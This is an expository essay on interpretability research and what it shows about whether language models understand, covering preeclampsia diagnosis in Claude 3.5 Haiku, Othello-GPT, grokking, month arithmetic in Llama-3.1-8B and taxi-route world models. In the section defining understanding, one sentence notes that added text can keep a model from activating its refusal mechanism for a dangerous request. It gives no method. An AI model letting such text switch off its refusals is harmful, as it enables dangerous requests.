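
In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a medical question. Haiku is a small, fast model from late 2024 whose exact size Anthropic has not published. The researchers described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and tests showed slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which other symptom the doctor should ask about if the doctor could ask about only one.

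The model's first choice was visual disturbances, and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, and the model did not name it before answering.

Lindsey's team found that the model identified the disease first and then recalled its other symptoms, as a doctor would. On the graph, the features for the woman's condition activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for the further symptoms. The model could have gone straight from the words in the prompt to the words in the answer, because phrases like "30 weeks", "headache" and "visual disturbances" often occur together in medical writing. In that case, the graph would have shown lines running directly from the prompt to the answer. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder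 or bile ducts, were also active but had less influence on the result.

The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features, and the model's first choice changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis, gallbladder disease. A doctor who had ruled out preeclampsia but still suspected the gallbladder might ask about the same symptom. If the suppression had merely damaged the model, its answer might have been nonsense or a symptom of no particular disease.

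So a feature for a disease that nobody had mentioned helped to cause the answer, and it led to the right symptoms. That meets both conditions for representation better than the Golden Gate experiment did. But it is one case, and it shows only that the model connects the disease with its symptoms. It does not show whether the model has information about *why* preeclampsia disturbs vision. The model could be like the pupil who knew that faulty wiring had burned down her house but didn't know how faulty wiring starts a fire.

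### Keeping track of a changing board

The symptoms of preeclampsia stay the same from one day to the next, but many other facts change. Some of the earliest evidence that a language model can keep track of such changes comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a line of her opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips them to her colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

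In a 2023 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a network with only eight layers, on lists of Othello moves. It followed the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and never received the rules or a picture of the board. To test whether it had just memorised games, the researchers excluded from its training all games that began in a certain way, about a quarter of all possible games. Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves in those games.

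Li's team then trained small separate networks, called probes, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A sceptic could reply that the probes had computed the board state themselves. Similarly, someone who knows enough meteorology can find the jet stream in a climate model's output, even if nothing in the model stands for the jet stream. Simple probes, which can only measure how far the activations point in a given direction, had done badly at first.

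Neel Nanda and colleagues largely answered this objection in the same year. Earlier researchers had tested whether probes could tell if a disc was black or white. Nanda and colleagues tested whether probes could tell if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and found that simple probes could read the whole board almost perfectly because the information was already there in a simple form.

Both teams also changed the network's record of the board. Li's team switched a disc from black to white, and Nanda's team erased one. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board but were illegal in the actual game. This shows that the network used this record to predict moves, which a successful probe alone could not have shown.

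However, Nanda's team noticed that the network seemed to rely less on its internal board towards the end of a game. They suggested that a cruder method may be good enough when few empty squares are left. Othello is also a very small world with complete information, and Beckmann and Queloz warn against assuming that a model that can follow 64 squares can also follow events in a hospital or a war.

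### From memorised sums to a rule

One simple circuit, or set of connected components, helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Suppose "Michael Jordan" appears in a text, and later "Michael" appears again. One attention component has already marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael". A later component finds that mark and raises the probability of "Jordan". The circuit works just as well on random tokens, so it does not depend on facts about Michael Jordan or explain how a model recalls them.

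A circuit for arithmetic comes closer to a principle that connects many facts. Researchers found one by studying grokking, a network's sudden shift from memorising examples to solving new ones. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this effect in 2022. They discovered it after someone went on holiday and forgot to stop training a small network on arithmetic.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how this kind of change happens. They trained a one-layer network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: 8 + 9 is 5, because the count starts again after 12. Their clock had 113 positions, so there were 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums to learn. They gave the network the answers to some of these sums, but not the rule. It soon got every training example right but still got most of the other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the other sums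 rose to almost 100%.

The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. On a clock with twelve positions, each step is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 9 becomes 270°, which add up to 510°. A full turn is 360°, so 510° is the same position as 150°, which is five steps, and the answer is 5. The network does not need a separate instruction to subtract 12, because going round the circle has the same effect.

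The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on a circle with a radius of 1. It combines them according to two formulas from school trigonometry:

- cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*
- sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

The angle 240° has a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 270° has a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. The formulas then give a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the point at 150°.

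The network still has to turn this point back into a number. It gives every possible answer a score, which is highest when that answer's angle matches the point. On a clock with twelve positions, the correct answer, 5, scores 1, the cosine of 0°, while its neighbours 4 and 6 each score 0.87, the cosine of 30°. On the network's clock of 113 positions, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart, so the numbers next to the correct answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell them apart reliably.

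The solution is to do the same sum on several circles that turn at different speeds. If each step is 60° instead of 30°, the neighbours score only 0.5. Unfortunately, 11 now falls in the same place as 5 and gets the same score. But the two circles disagree about 11, so adding their scores leaves 5 as the clear winner:

| Possible answer | Score with steps of 30° | Score with steps of 60° | Total |
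|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.37 |
| 11 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Nanda's network used five speeds. To check that this procedure produced its answers, the researchers disabled the components that carried it out and measured how well the network did from memory alone. They also tested the network with everything except those components disabled. By repeating both tests at different stages of training, they found that the procedure had been forming for some time before the network's accuracy on new sums shot up. The researchers had trained the network with a penalty for large connection strengths, which favours compact solutions over long lists of memorised answers. Accuracy shot up only as this penalty removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering.

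A network can therefore contain much of a sound procedure and fail a test of it. This account is also one of the most complete explanations of a procedure in a neural network, since it covers every step from the numbers to the answer. But the network had one layer and learned only modular addition. The researchers did not see the same shift from memorising to using the rule when they trained without the penalty for large connection strengths. A language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else that people write about, so the result does not show that it will also find a rule.

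### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Meta released the model in 2024, and it has 8 billion parameters in 32 layers, which is small by 2026 standards. The researchers asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock.

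To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. It does the addition in the MLP of layer 18, with the same components that it uses for ordinary sums. Earlier research had found that the model also represents the months as a circle with twelve positions, but it does not add months by moving round this circle the way Nanda's network moved round its clock. The circle is present at the word "August", but for the answer it becomes clearly detectable only several layers after the addition. The presence of a circular representation therefore doesn't prove that the model calculates with it.

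The adder consists mainly of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. They too use circles, but the circles suit a decimal system and repeat after 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. Take Queloz and Beckmann's example, "What month is eight months after June?" June is the sixth month, so the sum is 14. Each circle records only what remains after complete turns, so it cannot tell 14 from certain other numbers. In these experiments the sums for months went up to 36:

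| Steps in a full turn | Position of 14 | Sums up to 36 at the same position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | every even number |
| 5 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 14 | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 14 | 14 |

In theory, the circle with 50 steps would be enough by itself, but its positions are so close together that 13 and 15 look much like 14. The small circles separate such neighbours clearly. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums, the model put more probability on answers next to the right one. The circle with 100 steps seems to matter only for ordinary addition, where the sums are larger.

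Several neurons contribute to each circle. For example, when the question is about the time of day, one neuron for the five-step circle multiplies two signals. One signal is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron therefore responds strongly to "six hours after 15:00". Other neurons respond to other combinations, and the outputs of all these neurons add up to an arrow that points to the right place on the circle.

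Feucht and colleagues tested this account by copying part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, whatever the question was. When they copied the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. This worked in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114. The model never answered an ordinary sum with the name of a month. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

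The conversion from 14 to February is much less reliable than the addition. The model was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of the time when the count went past December. It had added correctly in many of the questions it got wrong. For instance, when asked for the month twenty months after October, it could arrive at 30 internally and then fail to turn 30 into June. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the conversion happens, and they could not explain how the model numbers the days of the week. Monday seemed to be 5 in some experiments, and Saturday seemed to be 0 in others.

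The study covers one model and only questions that involve counting forwards. Other models may add differently, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do with 36 + 59. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that a language model stores a separate list of answers for each kind of question. The same 28 neurons carry out the same procedure for clock and calendar questions, although nobody designed them to.

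A model that has a general procedure may not always use it well. Llama-3.1-8B was right about 81% of the time when asked, in the standard wording, which month comes a given number of months later, up to a year. When Feucht and colleagues instead asked when a pregnant woman would give birth, which required the same sums, the model was right only 19% of the time.

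## When internal evidence justifies saying that a model understands

Llama-3.1-8B contains a general procedure for addition, yet it usually fails to work out when a pregnant woman will give birth. It would be misleading to say simply that the model understands such sums, or that it does not. According to Queloz and Beckmann, both answers assume that someone who understands a subject has a single grasp of it, which shows in everything she does with it. That assumption works fairly well for people, but in a language model many mechanisms of uneven reliability work on the same answer in parallel. Queloz and Beckmann call this "polyphony", the critic Mikhail Bakhtin's word for the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels.

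### Many routes to one answer

They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's panel stands for a layer of the network, and the notes on the jury's table stand for the information that each layer passes on. Each panel reads the notes, adds its own and leaves. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides, but on the last day the jury has to give one verdict.

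One example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". But the model also links Dallas directly to Austin, and both routes contribute to the answer.

Models may also have backup components. Suppose GPT-2 has to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John hands a drink to somebody. It uses attention components that copy the right name, "Mary", into its prediction. If researchers suppress one of these components, others in later layers compensate.

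Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used the same task to test whether GPT-2 has one circuit for each ability. They searched for a small set of connections that could pick the right name with all the other connections switched off. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits they found, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both got every answer right. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit.

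The researchers then ran twenty searches. On average, the circuits had about 930 connections, roughly 3% of the network's total, and were right 99.6% of the time. Together they used 7,382 different connections, of which only 11 (0.15%) appeared in all twenty circuits. The penalty was not the main reason for this small overlap, because without it, when the searches differed only in their random starting points, the circuits still shared only 20 of 6,560 connections.

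This is strong evidence against a unique circuit, but some connections matter much more than others. Chen and colleagues found three that could do the task alone with 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full network made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. When the researchers removed all three from the circuits already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing between two names. New searches that excluded these connections found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy, unless the researchers treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

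A circuit that works alone may also be unable to take over when another circuit is removed from the full network. When Chen and colleagues removed the first of their two circuits, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although more than nine-tenths of the second circuit remained. The few connections the two circuits shared may have been crucial, or the rest of the network may have interfered.

### When a sound procedure is outweighed

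In a syllogism such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", the conclusion follows whatever the letters stand for. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) found a circuit that completes such arguments in three stages. The model first tends to repeat the first premise, which would give the answer B. It then suppresses B, the term that occurs in both premises. Finally, attention components bring C forward as the answer. The mechanism was still necessary when the arguments were about familiar things.

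But whether a model accepts an argument also depends on what the argument is about. If all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions, provided that there are any apples. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a model is less likely to accept this than an equally valid argument that apples are fruits, because mechanisms that respond to plausibility interfere with the one that responds to logical form. People make similar mistakes.

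In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) adjusted models' internal activity to separate an argument's validity from its plausibility. The models then relied less on content and judged arguments more accurately. This suggests that they already had information about validity, although the steering might have supplied some of it.

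In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in a simpler task, closing the right number of brackets in computer code. They studied models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Some components promoted the right answer across a wide range of inputs, while others promoted wrong answers, and the models made mistakes when the unreliable components had more influence. By strengthening the reliable components, the researchers raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100% without harming their general coding ability. So a model can score 0% on a task even when it has components that can do it.

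### The taxi that seemed to have no map

A network may also have good information about its subject but fail to track how it applies. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks with GPT-2's design on taxi routes through Manhattan. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from slight variations on these, and others from random routes. Each network received the start, the destination and the turns so far, and had to predict the next turn. It did not receive the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

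Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, but Vafa and colleagues argue that this proves little. They imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, although it keeps no record of the discs.

They therefore devised harder tests. If two routes end at the same corner, a network with a good map should allow the same turns after either one. If the routes end at different corners, the network should be able to tell them apart by some series of turns that is possible from only one. On these tests, the networks looked much less coherent. When the researchers drew the map implied by the networks' routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The networks also did much worse when forced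 to make detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside a network trained on random routes. They found a direction in its activity for each intersection by averaging over many rides. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could use these directions to identify the taxi's position on new rides at least 90% of the time.

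To test whether the network used this information, they changed its record of the taxi's location to another corner one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would be right from the new corner. It did so in only 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection instead, and never when they changed nothing. They also found a compass-like mechanism that favoured turns towards the destination. Without this mechanism, the taxi still obeyed the street plan but was much worse at reaching distant places.

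Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to how the network tracks the taxi's position. Its activity patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the taxi's position weakens. The signal for another intersection may then become stronger, and the network picks a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible where the taxi is. Training rides rarely led to this situation because they started about 9 moves from the destination, while the typical distance in the test of long rides was 32. The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of those long rides and on 25.6% of rides with forced detours.

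Many such mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. The network can also use its record of recent positions to find its place again. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal, the share of long rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The share of detour rides that reached the destination rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so losing track of the taxi explains only some of the failures on detours.

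In the networks trained on shortest routes, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections in one and 17.1% in another, which was trained on slightly varied routes. Vafa and colleagues therefore seem to have been right about networks of this kind. But their behavioural tests produced much the same results for a network with a map as for networks without one.

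### Two mistaken inferences

According to Queloz and Beckmann, researchers who look inside a model can also draw the wrong conclusion. They name two ways of going wrong. One, the *localisation fallacy*, goes like this:

1. In some cases, the model does a task with a particular sound circuit.
2. In other cases, that circuit is idle.
3. Therefore, nothing sound produces the model's answers in those other cases.
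4. Therefore, the model does not understand what it is doing there, and perhaps never did.

Step 3 follows only if the circuit is the model's only sound way of doing the task. That assumption is risky because GPT-2 has many circuits. Still, when the circuit is idle, we have one less reason to think the model understands. Whether it does is an open question until somebody finds another sound mechanism at work.

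Someone commits the *heuristic exclusion fallacy* when they find that a crude shortcut contributes to a model's answer and conclude that the model does not understand what it is doing. That conclusion may be reasonable about a pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "more", but several crude methods may be precise in combination. A sailor who takes a bearing on one lighthouse knows only that her ship is somewhere along a line, but she can find her position on that line by taking a bearing on a second lighthouse. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add 36 and 59 in a similar way, by combining a rough estimate with the correct last digit.

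A shortcut is a reason to distrust a model's answers when no other mechanism corrects it. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that learned to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It did this reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad reviews. Replacing a name often reversed the verdict, and no other mechanism corrected the shortcut.

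### A definition of understanding for language models

Queloz and Beckmann define understanding in terms of *sound circuitry*. This is a combination of features, links and circuits whose states correspond, not by accident, to the things in a subject that matter for the task and to how those things depend on one another. The circuitry must also use this correspondence to get the right answers. Soundness comes in degrees and is always relative to a particular task and range of cases.

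A model then understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from sound circuitry that the case has correctly brought into use and that controls the output. This sets four conditions:

1. *Sound circuitry is present.* The taxi networks trained on shortest routes probably fail here, since so few intersections can be found in them.
2. *The case activates it.* Adding certain text to a dangerous request, for example, can keep a model from activating the mechanism that would have made it refuse.
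3. *The model applies it correctly.* A taxi network may have an accurate map and still put the taxi on the wrong corner.
4. *It controls the output.* The syllogism circuit fails this condition when plausibility has more influence on the answer.

The circuitry need not be the same in every case, and it may consist of several mechanisms, each inadequate on its own. Even good circuitry may fail if the model has to answer immediately. Letting the model write out its working gives it more computation.

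Suppose the taxi network trained on random routes is near the destination on an ordinary ride. It activates the pattern for the correct corner, which favours the legal turns there, and the compass favours the turn that leads towards the destination. All four conditions hold, so by this definition the network understands what it is doing when it chooses that turn. Suppose it then makes an illegal turn on a long detour because it has mistaken one corner for another. The map is still present and active, but the third condition fails, so this turn does not come from understanding.

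Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its circuitry is, from the *hold* that this understanding has on its behaviour. A model's understanding has a firm hold if the model reliably activates the circuitry, applies it correctly and lets it control the output. The taxi networks give some idea of the difference:

| Network trained on | Intersections identified reliably | Long rides with no illegal move | Detour rides that reached the destination |
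|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0% |
| Varied shortest routes | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random routes, larger network | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random routes, smaller network | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% |

The two networks trained on random routes have maps of similar quality, but the smaller one confuses intersections about a third as often. Its map therefore has more influence on what it does. However, the first column doesn't measure depth alone, since researchers may fail to identify an intersection either because the network has no pattern for it or because the network uses the pattern inconsistently.

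This distinction affects how to improve a model. A network without a map needs to learn more about the streets, while one that has a map but keeps losing track of its position may only need training on longer rides.

### Can we do without the concept?

Some people think it doesn't matter whether a model understands anything as long as its outputs are good. Others would describe models only in terms of statistics and multiplication. Queloz and Beckmann reply with what they call the *reintroduction argument*:

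1. Anyone who relies on a model has to decide which of its outputs to trust.
2. A purely mathematical description fits good and bad outputs equally well.
3. A record of past success does not settle whether to trust the model in an unusual case.
4. The user therefore needs to know whether something that persists in the model from one case to the next makes it respond to what matters in the subject.
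5. To find out, she has to ask whether its answers would change with the causes, carry over to new cases and fit together, which is what accounts of understanding ask about.

Someone who says that the model only matches patterns still has to distinguish patterns that follow the structure of a disease from patterns that follow only the wording of medical articles. So even if she avoids the word "understanding", she uses the concept, or something very close to it.

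The first four steps are convincing, but the fifth needs more support. A sailor deciding whether to trust a barometer wants to know whether the needle is following the air pressure or has stuck. That is a question about the mechanism, and no one would describe it as asking whether the barometer understands the weather. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that a barometer reports only one thing, whereas a doctor may ask a model about a disease's causes, its course and what would happen if she changed the treatment. "Understanding" is the ordinary word for being able to handle such questions together, which is a good reason to use it for broad abilities. For a single narrow task, it may be enough to ask whether the circuitry is sound.

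### Freeborn's fractured understanding

Freeborn also thinks that neural networks can really understand things, but he compares them with the ideal of a scientific theory. He argues that in limited areas deep learning systems often have what he calls *systematic understanding*, with a reliable internal model that has a stable connection to its subject. However, according to his *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis*, they usually fall short of scientific understanding in three ways:

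- *The network's variables often do not match the natural ones for the subject.* Llama-3.1-8B's use of decimal circles to add months, when a year has twelve, is a plausible example.
- *The network does not explicitly derive complex facts from simpler ones.* A physicist can work out a planet's orbit from the law of gravity, whereas a network may predict the orbit without representing any such law.
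- *The network does little to unify its knowledge.* It tends to rely on many methods that each work in a limited area, and not on a few principles that apply everywhere.

This would explain how the same system can do something very difficult and then fail at something easy. The difficult task may fall within an area where one of its methods works well, and the easy task may fall just outside it.

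Freeborn's hypothesis is about neural networks in general. He says language models need separate treatment, because one must ask first whether they understand language and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world. The evidence about them is mixed, since a single adder that handles months, weekdays and hours is more unified than his hypothesis would suggest, but the conflict between logic and plausibility fits it well.

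Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken. They point out that having several mechanisms can make a model more accurate, and that redundant mechanisms make it harder to disable. But they and Freeborn are partly asking different questions. Freeborn asks how closely a network's knowledge resembles a good theory, while they ask whether sound circuitry produced a particular answer. Sound circuitry might produce a model's answer to a chemistry question even if its knowledge of chemistry is fragmentary.

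### Is this understanding, or only reliability?

Queloz and Beckmann's definition of understanding requires more than reliability, which is a reply to anyone who accepts all of this but says they have defined a trustworthy machine that need not understand anything. Block's lookup table would converse perfectly, but it fails their test because it has no parts that correspond to the things it is conversing about. A model that was right about every patient in one hospital because of a quirk in the hospital's records would also fail.

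Even so, the definition is easy to satisfy. A pocket calculator's circuits correspond to numbers, and they are always in use and always control what it does. Taken literally, the definition implies that the calculator understands what it is doing when it adds. Queloz and Beckmann can say that this understanding is extremely narrow, but many people will feel that "understanding" is the wrong word.

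Whether sound circuitry justifies saying that a model understands depends largely on which task the circuitry is sound for. Hills expects somebody who understands why a fact is so to be able to explain it, draw conclusions from the reasons and apply similar reasons elsewhere. Queloz and Beckmann treat these as separate abilities because a language model may have one without another. GPT-4o, for example, explained a rhyme scheme it could not follow. Claude 3.5 Haiku's link between preeclampsia and disturbed vision is sound for choosing what to ask the patient next. To understand *why* preeclampsia disturbs vision, the model would also need circuitry that represents how the disease affects the eyes or the brain, and would have to use it in new cases.

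The definition is therefore best read as an account of giving an answer for a good reason. Doing so takes more than reliability and is an important part of understanding why, but only a part.

### Can anyone check the interpretation?

Researchers have to interpret a network's activity before they can call its circuitry sound, and with enough freedom they could find a favorable interpretation of almost anything. Queloz and Beckmann require evidence for the interpretation that is independent of the claim that the circuitry is sound. Beckmann and colleagues provide some for the taxi network. They identified the pattern for each intersection from one set of rides and tested it on others. They also changed the taxi's recorded position, which tested the interpretation because the next turn might not have fit the new corner. They could read the latitude and longitude of intersections from the patterns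 very accurately, but they do not claim to have shown that the network uses this information. Because Queloz and Beckmann worked on both the taxi study and the definition, it would be useful for another group to repeat the experiments.

An explanation may produce the same outputs as the network and still describe the wrong process. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore require an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activity layer by layer. They also want explanations that an experiment could prove false.

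Many interpretations would not pass this test. Chen and colleagues found that one popular method picked out different circuits in GPT-2 when they changed only the names in the sentences, for instance from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be several useful ways to divide a network, but that doesn't remove the problem for Queloz and Beckmann. If one good description of how a model reached an answer shows a sound procedure, and an equally good one shows only unreliable shortcuts, nobody has yet established that the model understands what it is doing. Researchers would need an experiment for which the two descriptions predict different results.

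### From small models to the largest ones

Most of this evidence comes from models with no more than 8 billion parameters, and some comes from networks that perform only one task. Barez and colleagues warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and say it may widen as models grow.

Queloz and Beckmann cite research that suggests larger networks rely more on general procedures, even though they have more room to memorise. Training is less likely to get stuck on a poor solution in a wide network, and simple solutions make up a larger share of the possible ones. Larger models also have room to learn rare tasks, while small models learn mainly the common ones. These findings make it likely that large models can form sound circuitry, but they do not show that a particular model uses it for a particular task.

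Queloz and Beckmann answer that researchers can assess how a model does one thing without explaining the whole model. They can look for the relevant features, alter them and see whether the answers change as expected. AI companies increasingly publish some evidence of this kind with new models. Where it is missing, users can still check whether a model does well on new problems, ignores irrelevant changes and responds to relevant ones.

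The newest models also write out long chains of reasoning, so no single pass through the network explains the final answer. In a study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, Venhoff and colleagues compared a model trained to reason this way with the original model it was made from. The original model already contained patterns for moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. When the researchers trained a simple program to choose the next move and steer the original model towards it, they closed most of the gap between the two models. The original model had lacked control over when to use abilities it already had.

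The case that the largest models understand therefore still rests mainly on their behaviour. The work on small models is most useful for interpreting that behaviour, because it shows that a model may fail by using good circuitry poorly or succeed through a shortcut that happens to work.

### Is this only more syntax?

Searle would not have accepted the map in the taxi network as evidence of understanding. If the man in the room worked through the network's calculations, he would write down the numbers that stand for a corner on Broadway without knowing that they had anything to do with a street. Identifying those numbers teaches us a lot about the program, but the program is still a set of rules for handling numbers. If syntax is not enough for semantics, then even detailed knowledge of the syntax is not enough to show that the program understands.

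This reply is correct but incomplete. Williams and colleagues distinguish the part of a system that carries a content from the content itself. Experiments can show which pattern in the network changes the taxi's next turn, but we need a theory of content to explain why that pattern is about a corner in Manhattan. The match between the network's map and the streets is not enough to explain this, because the map would also fit any other city with exactly the same plan. Coelho Mollo and Millière would add that the network learned from routes through Manhattan, and that training preserved the patterns because they carried information about its streets. If they are right, the experiments provide much of the evidence needed to show that the patterns are about Manhattan, but Searle's view implies that no experiment of this kind could show it.

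Interpretability research weakens two of the ideas that make the Chinese Room persuasive. The man in the room could follow the taxi network's rules for years without noticing that they contain something organised like a street map, so his ignorance is poor evidence of what a system contains. The map also doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the numbers as a map. When researchers changed the taxi's recorded position, the network's next turn changed to suit the new corner, and this would have happened even if nobody had known what the numbers stood for.

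A doctor who agrees with Searle could still use Queloz and Beckmann's four conditions. She would say that the model computes the diagnosis soundly, but she would not say that it understands the disease. She would still have the same grounds for trusting its answer as a doctor who says it does understand.

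## Whether intelligence requires explaining the world, not only predicting it

A doctor may trust a model's diagnosis without caring whether the model can explain why the disease disturbs vision. But some critics think the ability to give such explanations separates intelligence from very good guessing.

### The falling apple

The best-known statement of this view appeared in the *New York Times* a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, ask the reader to imagine holding an apple and letting it go. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity. They call explanation "the mark of true intelligence". Their argument runs as follows:

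1. *Intelligence requires explanation.* An intelligent being can say what could and could not be the case, as well as what is, was and will be.
2. *Language models only describe and predict.* They learn what is probable, without supposing any causes or laws.
3. *Therefore, language models are not intelligent.*

To support premise 2, Noam Chomsky and colleagues discuss how children learn to speak. According to Chomsky's theory, children are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn. Chomsky and colleagues claim that a language model learns languages humans cannot learn just as easily as those they can, and that it can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round. They argue that such a system cannot tell the possible from the impossible.

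They also borrow the philosopher Karl Popper's point that scientists look for powerful theories that seem improbable beforehand. Einstein's idea that mass bends space-time was very improbable, but it explains why apples fall. This is true of science but proves little about language models, because a probable sentence can state an improbable theory. For example, the most likely continuation of "Einstein thought that mass" is "bends space-time".

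Any current chatbot will produce the sentence "the apple would not have fallen but for gravity". This proves little, because it might have picked up the sentence as the pupil picked up "faulty wiring". Premise 2 is therefore more plausible if it means that a model has nothing inside it that works like a theory of why things fall, rather than that a model cannot produce the explanation.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

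The computer scientist Judea Pearl has described more exactly what such a theory would let somebody do. He distinguishes three levels of causal question:

1. *Association: what does seeing one thing tell me about another?* If the needle of a barometer drops, a storm is probably coming.
2. *Intervention: what will happen if I do something?* If I push the needle down with my finger, will there be a storm?
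3. *Counterfactual: what would have happened if things had been different?* A boat sank in yesterday's storm. Would it have sunk if it had stayed in the harbour?

Suppose there are 20 storms in 100 days, and a barometer's needle is low on 25 days, 18 of which are stormy. The chance of a storm is 20% on an average day but 72% when the needle is low. If a child pushes the needle down every morning, there will still be storms on 20% of days. Nobody could work this out from records of an untouched barometer without also knowing that low air pressure moves the needle and helps bring the storm, while the needle has no effect on the weather.

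Even an experiment may leave a counterfactual question open. Suppose half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who take a placebo. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and keep ill everyone who would have recovered. The trial results would be the same either way. But if Mrs Jones took the drug and stayed ill, then without it she would have stayed ill in the first case and recovered in the second.

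Pearl used these levels to argue that a machine that learns only from passive observation can't get beyond association, however much data it has. This is a serious difficulty for a network that receives only barometer readings and weather reports, but less so for a language model, because people write about experiments and explain their results. A model can learn from a book that pushing a barometer's needle down does not cause storms, just as most people learn the results of experiments they have never done. It might still only be repeating the book, so somebody has to test it on cases the book does not cover.

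### Deutsch and new explanations

For the physicist David Deutsch, the intelligence that matters is the ability to create new explanations, so a machine that could recite every known theory would not have it.

In Deutsch's view, a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace the grief with anger, or Demeter with another god, and the myth would account for winter just as well. The real explanation is that the earth's axis is tilted, and nobody can change its details so freely. Unlike the myth, it also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

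Few people produce a new scientific theory, but Deutsch thinks that everyone creates explanations. A child learning to talk, for example, has to guess what other people mean and correct the guesses that fail.

In a public conversation in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch what would change his mind. Altman imagined a future model that had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could describe how it chose the problem and solved it. Deutsch said he thought this would convince him. The theory would be a new explanation of the physical world, and the description would be a separate explanation of the model's own work.

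### Animals that don't theorise

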